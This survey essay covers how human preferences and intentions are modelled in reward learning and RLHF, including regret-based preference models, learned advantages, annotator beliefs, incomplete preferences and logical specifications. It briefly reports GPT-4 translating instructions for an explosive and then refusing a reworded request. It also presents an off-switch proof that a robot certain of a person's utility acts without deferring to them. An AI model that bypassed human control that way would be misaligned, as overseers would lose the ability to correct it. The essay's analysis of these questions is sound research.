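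Fitting β also requires a known reward, or a way to estimate the reward and β together. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a reward function and asked them to act on it, which they admit may be difficult outside the laboratory. The whole approach also assumes that people's answers vary around a stable reward. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swapped the face a participant had chosen for the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and confidently gave reasons for choices they had never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts this method to people who give feedback to language models, and argues that the way researchers ask for a preference may shape the answer. If asking partly creates the preference, adjusting β is the wrong correction, because the person had no fixed reward to misreport.

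## What people judge when they compare behaviour, and what they believe

A modeller may know a person's options, how noisy their choices are and how they treat nearly identical options, and still not know what the person is judging. This is clearest when people compare short clips of a machine at work, because most clips stop before the task ends. A viewer could judge what the machine has achieved by the end of the clip, or whether it acted sensibly given what should happen next. The viewer could also be wrong about that.

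### Reward collected or distance from the best

Most methods assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards for each step in it. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the sums for two clips to calculate the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

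Let V(s) be the highest total reward that the machine could expect to collect from situation s onwards. If nothing depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)).

The part in brackets is the reward the machine has collected plus the most it can still collect. A clip has a regret of 0 if every action in it was among the best available, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The model uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the negative of the regret as the score.

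Suppose a delivery van on a grid loses 1 for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is four moves away. In clip A it makes two moves towards the destination. In clip B it makes two moves away from it and picks up the only coin nearby. The partial return is −2 for A and −1 for B, so with β = 1 the usual model predicts that people will prefer B 73 per cent of the time.

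From the start, the best possible total is 50 − 4 = 46. After A, the van is two moves from its destination and can still collect 48, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. After B, it is six moves away and can still collect 44, so the regret is 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer A 95 per cent of the time. Both predictions use the same reward function.

If outcomes depend on chance, the regret of a step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the machine can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. This regret doesn't depend on how lucky the outcome was. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but a positive regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

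*SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret model assumes evaluators know, or can estimate, how each action compares with the best one. It proposes a model between the two that requires evaluators to know less.

The two accounts agree in one special case. If two trajectories start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the one with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare whole trajectories instead of clips to reduce errors from a wrong choice model, but people then have to watch much more behaviour for each answer.

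### What fifty people preferred

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery task like the one above, on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and brick roads and roadblocks carried smaller penalties. The researchers described these rewards as sums of money and let participants drive the van themselves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

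The measure of each model's fit was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual answers. Guessing 50 per cent every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent. Regret fitted the answers better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

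Pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount provide more direct evidence. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, which partial return alone cannot explain.

The researchers also used the answers to learn reward functions. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The comparison somewhat favoured partial return, since the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to improve its results. Without those pairs, the partial return model produced driving worse than random moves.

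The study's researchers taught participants the reward function, so the results show how people turn a given reward into judgments, but not that people normally have a reward function. The task also involved no chance, so the results don't show whether participants judged the quality of the decisions or how promising the final position was.

### Which reward the answers determine

Knox and colleagues also argue that regret would be the better basis for people's answers if we could choose the basis. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of a given length, any reward function that fits regret-based answers perfectly has the same best policies as the true one, though its numerical values may differ.

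The proof depends on regret having a minimum of zero. A clip reaches this minimum exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the optimal clips are the ones people don't tend to reject in favour of any other. Any reward function that reproduces all the preferences must therefore rank the same clips highest. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each situation, and so determine the best policies.

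Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose a machine can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe option would be better. But someone who always prefers the clip with the higher partial return would rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so their answers would not show whether the machine should gamble. Someone who judged by regret would prefer either gambling clip to the safe one when the prize was 11, and the safe clip to either gambling clip when it was 9.

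Random errors in people's answers can solve this problem for partial return, because the frequency of each answer then shows how large the difference is. But they cannot help when tasks vary in length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it changes no preference. For the van, it changes the reward per move from −1 to +1, which makes driving around forever the best policy. Under the regret model, this change would reverse many preferences, so it would not fit people's answers.

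A third difficulty is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If each clip contains a single action, partial return gives no information about the discount rate, although the best policy can depend on it.

These results describe what we could learn from people's answers if those answers followed one model exactly. Partial return is also easier to compute because it is a simple sum, while computing regret requires the learning program to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers.

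### When the learned score is an advantage

Developers usually fit the partial-return model whatever people are really judging. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) works out what they get if people judge by regret. The standard method gives each step a number, adds up the numbers in each clip and adjusts them to fit the preferences. If the preferences come from regret, the numbers that fit are values of the optimal advantage function,

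A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. In the van example, each of the two steps towards the destination has a true reward of −1 but an advantage of 0. If the van takes two steps away and collects the coin on the first, the rewards for those steps are 0 and −1, and the advantages are −1 and −2. The developer can't tell from the fit to people's answers that the network has learned advantages instead of rewards.

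If the advantages are exact, using them as rewards does no harm to the policy. The highest total the machine can get is 0, and only by choosing a best action every time. Learning can also be faster, because each advantage already includes an action's later effects. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with advantages than with the true rewards. But the extra training is unnecessary, since the machine could choose the action with the highest advantage in each situation.

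Learned advantages contain errors, and comparisons of equally long clips don't show whether the same constant has been added to every advantage. Suppose every advantage is 1.1 too high. If the van moves one step towards its destination and then one step back, it scores 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. It can repeat this forever for an unlimited score, so a program that maximises the total will never deliver anything. If every such loop has a negative total, the program will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Choosing the action with the highest advantage in each situation avoids both problems, because the constant doesn't change which action ranks first.

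Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no reward for the extra steps. This moved the highest score in each situation closer to zero and considerably improved results in simulated grids, but it did not eliminate the bias.

They apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers often train a language model to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn of a conversation, without counting how the answer affects later turns. If the score is a reward, this is an arbitrary decision to ignore the future. The same training procedure is correct if the score is an advantage, because the annotator has already considered the future.

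This is a neat explanation of why the method might work, but it is not evidence that annotators think several turns ahead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that, when models reason in steps, people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by comparing it with the best outcome they can imagine. It argues that adding up the rewards so far does not capture this comparison.

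The distinction also matters if developers want to reuse what they have learned. When a road closes, the van's penalty for each move stays the same, but the best direction may change. The true reward function remains correct, but a van that follows the old advantages may keep heading towards the closed road.

### Beliefs about the machine

The regret model assumes that people imagine the best possible behaviour after a clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead imagine what this particular machine would do. Their model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the person expects the machine to follow.

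Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safe road. The time saved on the short road is worth 10, and a fall is worth −100. Someone who expects the car to fall 2 per cent of the time values the short road 7.8 more than the long one (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100). Someone who expects it to fall 20 per cent of the time values the short road 12 less. These two people want the same things but should give opposite answers. If the learning program assumes that both expect perfect driving, it will infer that the second person cares little about time or has some other reason to like the long road.

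Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real answers. One group of participants watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but either saved time or took more care. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crashes preferred careful driving more than those who saw the safe car (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study is evidence that beliefs affect answers, but it gives little idea of how much they do so in ordinary feedback.

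An evaluator who knows the machine's limits does not always train it better. In simulations on a grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the machine moved at random and how often the evaluator expected it to. When the machine moved at random half the time, an evaluator who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who expected no random moves. When it moved at random a tenth of the time, the evaluator who expected no random moves did better, with an average return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the one who knew the true rate.

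### Beliefs about the world

People giving demonstrations can also be mistaken about what their own actions do. Suppose someone steers a robot with two keys and wants it to go to either the left or the right side of a room. They press the key they think leads there three times out of four. The robot initially assigns equal probability to both goals, and the person presses the left key three times in a row.

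If the robot assumes that the person understands the keys, it assigns a 96 per cent probability to the person wanting the left side, and if it assumes that the person has the keys the wrong way round, it assigns the same probability to the right side. If it treats both beliefs as equally likely whatever the goal, the probability of each side stays at 50 per cent, however often the person presses the key. Changing β changes the probabilities the robot assigns when it assumes one belief, but cannot show which belief the person holds.

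In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) avoid this difficulty by first watching people carry out tasks with known goals. If someone who is trying to go left presses the key for going right, the robot can learn that they misunderstand the controls. It can then use this to interpret their actions when their goal is unknown. The method still uses a Boltzmann model, but calculates the value of each action from what the person expects that action to do.

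In a grid world, the researchers scrambled the controls without the simulated user's knowledge. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the real controls, inferred the wrong reward function. Estimating the user's beliefs first produced an accurate reward function. Estimating the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

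The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and behaved as if they underestimated gravity. The version of the game that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real one. The researchers used this slower version to help the players. For each key press, a program calculated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game.

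With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the craft also moved 30 per cent more slowly, which may have made the game easier whether or not the program had identified the players' beliefs correctly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. Whether players have mistaken beliefs or simplify when they plan, it would be a mistake to treat every crash as evidence of what they wanted.

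### People who are still finding out

In these examples the person knows what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who does not know yet, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. An early choice of a documentary may show only curiosity, so a program that assumes the viewer already knows their taste may misread it. In this model the viewer has a fixed reward function and gradually learns it from experience, while the program sees only which films the viewer chooses.

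What the program can infer depends on how the viewer learns. If the viewer is a no-regret learner, their average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time, and the program can identify their favourite genre reasonably well by guessing the one they watched last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the viewer's own total shortfall.

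The program cannot generally learn how much the viewer likes the other genres. Suppose a viewer always chooses thrillers. They may like only thrillers, or they may like all genres equally. Both reward functions make this behaviour optimal, so no method can tell them apart, and any estimate will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

A viewer who follows the Boltzmann model reveals more, because they keep watching genres they like less. If β is known, the logarithms of how often they choose each genre give the rewards up to an added constant, as with any choices that obey Luce's axiom. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that reward estimates made this way improve over time if the viewer's own estimates do.

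So the less efficient viewer is easier to understand, but only if the program correctly models why they keep choosing inferior films. A viewer who likes variety could choose films with the same frequencies. The researchers also acknowledge that the Boltzmann model describes people with limited abilities poorly, since its viewer has to estimate every reward accurately to make errors in the right proportions.

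### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people fit the model, rather than the reverse. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) applies this approach to a teacher's false beliefs about what a learning program knows. When the teacher's behaviour suggests such a mistake, the program displays what it has already learned so that the teacher can choose a more useful lesson.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) go further by trying to change the standard people judge by. They used the delivery task again and taught every participant its rewards. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised using it. The researchers gave a third group no extra training but replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either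 "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Significant shift towards partial return | Significant shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Training, same task | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | yes | no |
| Changing the question | 9 | yes | no |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out before they reached the new task. Participants without special training also judged more by regret than by partial return, which left less room for a shift. In a version of the task with random teleportation, the researchers designed a question to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it significantly moved answers towards regret instead. These results show that wording and training can matter, but most groups had only nine or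 ten people, so the results are a weak guide to which wording to use.

Closer agreement between people's answers and the model usually led to a better learned reward. People trained in partial return did follow it more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed relatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that partial return does not identify the reward. Even answers that fit the model exactly can lack information needed to learn the reward.

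The researchers say they want to change how people express their reward function, not the function itself. Their experiments could not test whether they succeeded, because participants were applying rewards the researchers had given them. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of correct rewards. If an annotator learns to judge only immediate outcomes, we should expect them to prefer a clip of a car speeding towards a wall that ends before the impact to a clip of a car that avoids the crash but gets scraped. That preference is correct about which clip contains less damage, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the annotator's view of how to drive.

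Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that feedback is better understood as a survey measurement than as an observation of a stable preference. They cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed those answers would train an AI system. Some annotators overrode their own judgment to teach the system the norms they thought it should have. Whoever designs the question therefore partly decides whether the data describe what annotators like, what they think a machine should do, or how well they can follow a scoring rule.

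Giving people accurate information is less problematic than telling them which standard to use. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration, which shows annotators a representative sample of the machine's behaviour, from manipulation, which might involve hiding its failures in order to get the desired answers. But even an honest instruction to judge by regret requires people to set aside something they may care about, such as whether a risky decision turned out well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, collecting answers under more than one standard. Answers based on partial return can show that someone would rather win a lottery than lose it, while answers based on regret can show that they think buying the ticket is unwise.

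## The view that intent is not a quantity

When annotators set aside their own taste to teach a machine the norms they think it should follow, their answers are evidence about those norms, and only indirectly about what the annotators like. People who hold the fourth view think feedback is usually evidence of this kind, about goals, plans, reasons and norms, which a score at best summarises.

### What the word "reward" covers

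Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers use "reward" for several different things. It can mean how desirable a situation is in itself, how useful it is as a step towards something else, a biological signal that helps an animal learn, or a marker for the goal. For example, a robot may have learned to give entering the kitchen a reward of 1 because its owner always sends it there. The owner may want the robot in the kitchen, or may want coffee, which is there. The reward fits both explanations, but if the owner moves the coffee machine to the hall, it fits only the first.

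Other formalisms treat goals and intentions separately. Since the early 1970s, AI researchers have written goals as logical conditions that a course of events either meets or fails. The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as partial plans, which settle some steps and leave others open. For example, someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday may not have chosen a seat but has stopped considering Paris.

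"Preference" is ambiguous too. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. That ordering can represent a tendency to choose one of them, liking it more, or judging it better overall. A smoker who wants to quit may prefer a cigarette in the first two senses but not in the third.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object mainly that people construct their preferences from reasons. Two editors might both prefer paper A to paper B, one because A's result is newer and the other because A is better written. If B's author then rewrites it clearly, only the second editor has a reason to change their mind. A single score for each paper, fitted to the editors' past choices, cannot predict this difference.

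A defender of scores can make them depend on features, for example by scoring a paper as three times its novelty plus its clarity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but give two replies. The first is that values are often not observable features. Judging whether a paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. This is a good argument against simple features but not against numbers, because a reward function can use the result of any computation. The second reply, which is more serious, is that a weighted sum assumes people can always trade one value off against another.

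Their alternative divides a decision into three stages. First, a separate procedure for each value rates or ranks the options. Next, the person combines these ratings or rankings as far as they can in the circumstances, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. Finally, they choose using whatever ordering results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say one way to build such a model is with a reward that has several components, one per value. The model can therefore contain numbers, as long as it doesn't require them to be combined into a single number.

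### The small-improvement test

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother, and he finds neither option better. That could mean the options are equally good, but philosophers have a test that is meant to rule this out.

Let A be joining, B staying, and A+ a slightly improved version of A in which he would contribute a little more to the war. He prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equally good, he would also have to prefer A+ to B, but the small improvement doesn't settle his choice. So A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give A and B the same number, and A+ would then have a higher number than B.

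Some philosophers reply that one option is better and the student just doesn't know which. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without arguing against it. Another possibility is that people fail to notice small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person with a single utility function who has a preference only when two options differ in utility by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the utilities are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.2 for A+. This person prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. The test would count A and B as incomparable, even though one number per option explains all of this person's preferences.

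A larger improvement can distinguish between the two explanations. For the person with the threshold, raising A's utility by more than 2 always makes A noticeably better than B, because B started at most 1 above A. If the student is still torn after an improvement more than twice the smallest he can notice, a fixed threshold cannot be the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

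Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise such cases because their designers build them to optimise. The planner in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted terms for objectives such as safety, comfort and progress, and picks the path with the best total, so it always produces a ranking. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It can therefore keep options that nobody finds hard to rank, such as, in Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. It also can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. If one basket has more apples and another has more oranges, it keeps both, whether the shopper is torn between them or doesn't mind which they get.

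### What forced choices record

Most comparison data come from people who had to pick one of two options. People who are torn, indifferent or guessing may all pick each option half the time, so their records look the same.

Benavoli and colleagues model someone who is torn between two utilities. Each time this person has to choose, they give the first utility a weight w and the second 1 − w, and w varies a little around its usual value t. They then choose option x over option y with probability of about

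P(x over y) = Φ( (t · Δ₁ + (1 − t) · Δ₂) / (τ · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ).

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y on the two utilities, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1.

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a person always chooses x if it is better by 0.5 on both utilities, because the denominator is zero. If x is better by 3 on the first and worse by 2 on the second, its average advantage is still 0.5, but the person chooses it only 84 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility will treat the other 16 per cent as mistakes. The person makes those choices because they are torn between the two utilities, and they never pick an option that is worse on both.

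Many forced choices together can show that a simple score model fails, but that failure does not show that the options are incomparable. Suppose A has utilities of 2 and 0, B has 0 and 2, and A+ has 2.2 and 0.2. A person splits evenly between A and B and always chooses A+ over A, but chooses A+ over B only 69 per cent of the time. If each option had one score and choices depended only on the difference between scores, the person would choose A+ over B as often as over A. But the prison inmates who compared rectangles produced a similar pattern while judging a single quantity.

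Mistaking indecision for error affects whether a machine lets people overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues prove, in a version of the off-switch game, that deferring to a person is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of the person's utility but expects them to make mistakes. Such a robot will treat indecision as a mistake and act without asking. A robot that is uncertain about the person's utility may still defer, so the proof does not support their broader conclusion that the current procedure for aligning AI systems is flawed from the start.

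Their remedy is a likelihood in which a person offered two options keeps only one if it is better on every utility, and otherwise keeps both. For example, a person choosing between an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and one with 7.25 and 1.79 keeps only the first, but keeps both if the second has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88. In a simulation, a program learned two utilities from 100 such choices, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options.

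This also avoids part of Wang's objection to Pareto optimisation. The program infers the utilities from choices, without being told in advance that cake is an objective. If someone always chooses to prevent the Holocaust, the program will learn that this option is better on both utilities. The likelihood still contains numbers, but it does not assume that a person can reduce them to a single number.

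### Goals as logical specifications

A logical specification states a goal without any numbers. Linear temporal logic, a common language for this, combines statements about single moments using "and", "or" and "not", together with "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula "eventually at the door, and never on the rug" is either true or false of a robot's whole path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logics for goals that extend over time, and cite 2018 work by Shah and others on learning such specifications from people's behaviour.

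A simple likelihood for demonstrations assumes that the person picks at random among the routes that satisfy the specification. Suppose the household robot considers two equally likely candidate specifications. One is to reach the door without touching the rug, and three routes satisfy it. The other is to reach the door within ten steps, and seven routes satisfy it. The owner demonstrates a route that satisfies both. Its likelihood is 1/3 under the first candidate and 1/7 under the second, so the candidates' probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3.

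The rug specification becomes more probable because fewer routes satisfy it, so an owner who had it in mind was more likely to pick this route. The calculation uses no reward, but it assumes something about how people choose. If the owner had stepped on the rug once by accident, the robot would have ruled out the rug specification, unless its model allowed for mistakes.

The next day a chair blocks the demonstrated route, and the robot has three plans left. It can take a long detour, walk straight across the rug, or squeeze along the rug's edge, which is quick but has a 20 per cent chance of touching the rug.

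| Plan | Chance of keeping off the rug (probability 0.7) | Chance of arriving within ten steps (probability 0.3) | Chance of satisfying the true specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long detour | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Straight across | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Along the edge | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |

The most natural rule is to pick the plan most likely to satisfy the true specification, which sends the robot along the edge. This rule turns the specifications back into a numerical score, an expected utility, in which a path that reaches the door gets 0.7 if it keeps off the rug and another 0.3 if it arrives within ten steps. The logic itself doesn't determine which rule to use, and a robot that acted on the more probable specification alone would take the detour.

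That score is not a sum of separate scores for each step. The first step onto the rug lowers a path's score by 0.7, while the second does not lower it further, because the path has already broken the rule. A fixed penalty for each step on the rug cannot reproduce this. Rewards for single steps can, but only if the robot's description of its current situation includes whether it has touched the rug and how many steps it has taken.

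According to Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, most methods for pursuing a goal written as a logical formula turn the formula into an automaton, a simple device that tracks progress towards satisfying it. They add the automaton's state to the machine's description of its surroundings and construct a reward for the combination. Engineers who start from a logical goal therefore usually end up designing a reward as well. Shao notes that earlier methods guaranteed to find the best policy are impractical, because it is unclear how to set their parameters and they need too much experience.

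### Intentions as reasons for acting

An action has many results, and only some of them are the reason for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of their action if some other action would become at least as good once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, the fire leaves him 40 better off. If he were guaranteed the payout without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car,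 even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

The general condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would have left them].

U is the agent's utility, π is the policy it follows and π′ is an alternative. The set Y must contain no unnecessary outcomes, which matters when someone has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 6, and helping people, impressing her friends and paying less tax are each worth 4 to her. Giving leaves her 6 better off. If she kept the money and were guaranteed one of these benefits anyway, she would be only 4 better off, but with any two she would be 8 better off. Each benefit therefore belongs to a minimal set, a pair that would make keeping the money at least as good as giving, so she intends all three. She also gets a newsletter, but it belongs to no minimal set, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

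Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's utility, but Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. To find out why someone walks around a rug, we could cover it with plastic so it stays clean whatever they do. If they then walk across it, keeping it clean was a reason for the detour. We learn this from the change in their behaviour, without estimating how much they care about the rug.

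The two versions agree only under strong conditions. The agent must choose the best policy under every possible change to its surroundings, and must switch policies only when the new one is strictly better. The observer must have the same correct picture of causes and effects as the agent, and must be able to make enough changes to the agent's surroundings. In theory, the observer should also check every minimal set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible.

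Ordinary people break these conditions. Someone who first went around the rug to keep it clean may keep doing so out of habit after we cover it with plastic. Someone torn between two routes may switch, but not because of the plastic.

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to AI systems. Other researchers had trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, which counts as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

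The test was harder to interpret with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. An observer who tries to hold one outcome fixed by describing it in words can easily change something else too.

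The behavioural test doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function, but the theorem that justifies it assumes that the agent has one. Still, the test identifies the agent's aim, which a score leaves out. Starting the fire is worth 40 to Bob, but we can't tell from that number alone whether he was after the money or Alice's car.

### When goals reduce to a reward

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain what it takes to prove a claim like this.

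The starting point is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to gambles over whole courses of events. It assumes that a person can rank any two gambles, that the rankings are transitive and change continuously with the probabilities, and that mixing each of two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better. If these four axioms hold, every course of events has a utility.

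Dividing that utility into rewards for single steps requires more. Subramani and colleagues report that three papers, including *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Michael Bowling and others, add axioms about preferences over time and prove that step-by-step rewards are then enough. The discount on later rewards may have to vary from step to step. The value of a course of events then has the form

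value = reward for the first step + discount × value of the rest.

If step-by-step rewards are added up with a positive discount, the preference between two futures cannot depend on what came before them. But someone who would rather stay at home may prefer to go out if they have promised to meet a friend. Step-by-step rewards can capture this only if the description of the current state includes the promise.

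David Abel and others proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable step-by-step reward. One of them has the form of an "exclusive or". In a simple illustration, a robot paints two doors, one after the other, and the owner wants one red and one blue, in either order. At the second door, blue must earn more than red if the first door is red, and less if it is blue. The robot has no record of the first door's colour, so no step-by-step reward can meet both requirements.

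The problem disappears if the robot remembers the first colour, or if we give a utility to the finished pair of doors. Objections based on promises, the order of events or rules that one can break only once therefore apply to step-by-step rewards with too little memory, and do not show that intent is not a quantity.

Other objectives can't be expressed by assigning a utility to each whole course of events. Suppose a clinic wants each urgent patient to have at least a 95 per cent chance of being seen within an hour, and doesn't care how far it exceeds this. If being seen in time has the higher utility, a 99 per cent chance must be better than 95, but the clinic considers them equally good. If it doesn't, a 90 per cent chance must be at least as good as 95, but the clinic considers it worse. Subramani and colleagues prove the general result and show that one can still give each policy a number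 by applying a cut-off after averaging over courses of events.

When some goals take strict priority over others, even one number per policy may not be enough to rank the policies. Benavoli and colleagues want a machine to obey an instruction to shut down before it considers any other task. If obeying earns a fixed bonus, enough additional tasks will outweigh it. If the bonus is infinite, the tasks make no difference to the total, so the machine cannot choose between two obedient plans. They therefore propose two utilities, with the second used only to break ties in the first. A single large bonus would also work if the number of tasks were limited. But Subramani and colleagues show that some priority orderings over policies cannot be represented by giving each policy a number.

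Incomparability is a more fundamental problem. If a person finds two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, then no utility function can represent that person's preferences exactly, however much of the history it takes into account. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including temporal logic and rewards with several components. As they define them, all 17 rank every pair of policies as better, worse or equal. Replacing the reward with a logical formula therefore does not help if policies are ranked by their probability of satisfying it.

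Defenders of utility can answer that rational people have no incomparable options, because anyone who did could be exploited. Someone who prefers A+ to A and finds B incomparable to both might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to 2023 replies by Thornley and Petersen, on which a person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up A+, they would refuse to swap B for A. This is a good answer, but it makes their choices depend on what they were offered earlier, so a machine that learns from those choices has to know about the earlier offers.

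The alternatives to rewards also have limits. In a world without chance, a fixed policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so one formula cannot rank three such policies from best to worst. But a formula can be stricter than a discounted reward. A robot with a one in a thousand chance of touching the rug at each step will almost certainly touch it if it runs forever, so its probability of satisfying "never on the rug" is 0, while a robot that never touches the rug has a probability of 1. As the chance per step falls towards zero, the discounted penalty shrinks smoothly to zero, but the probability of satisfying the formula stays at 0 until the chance is exactly zero, when it jumps to 1. Subramani and colleagues prove that adding a finite memory does not remove this difference. Their result is compatible with the methods that Shao describes, because those methods aim to find the best policy,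 while the result concerns whether a reward ranks all policies correctly.

The objection from reasons applies to any utility function, even one that reproduces every choice, and equally to a table of pairwise preferences. Either can be completely accurate about what the two editors prefer and still omit their reasons, which we need to know when the papers change.

### Roles and norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for rewards in some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a score may represent their preferences well. It is harder to represent preferences this way for general assistants that work in many contexts over a long time.

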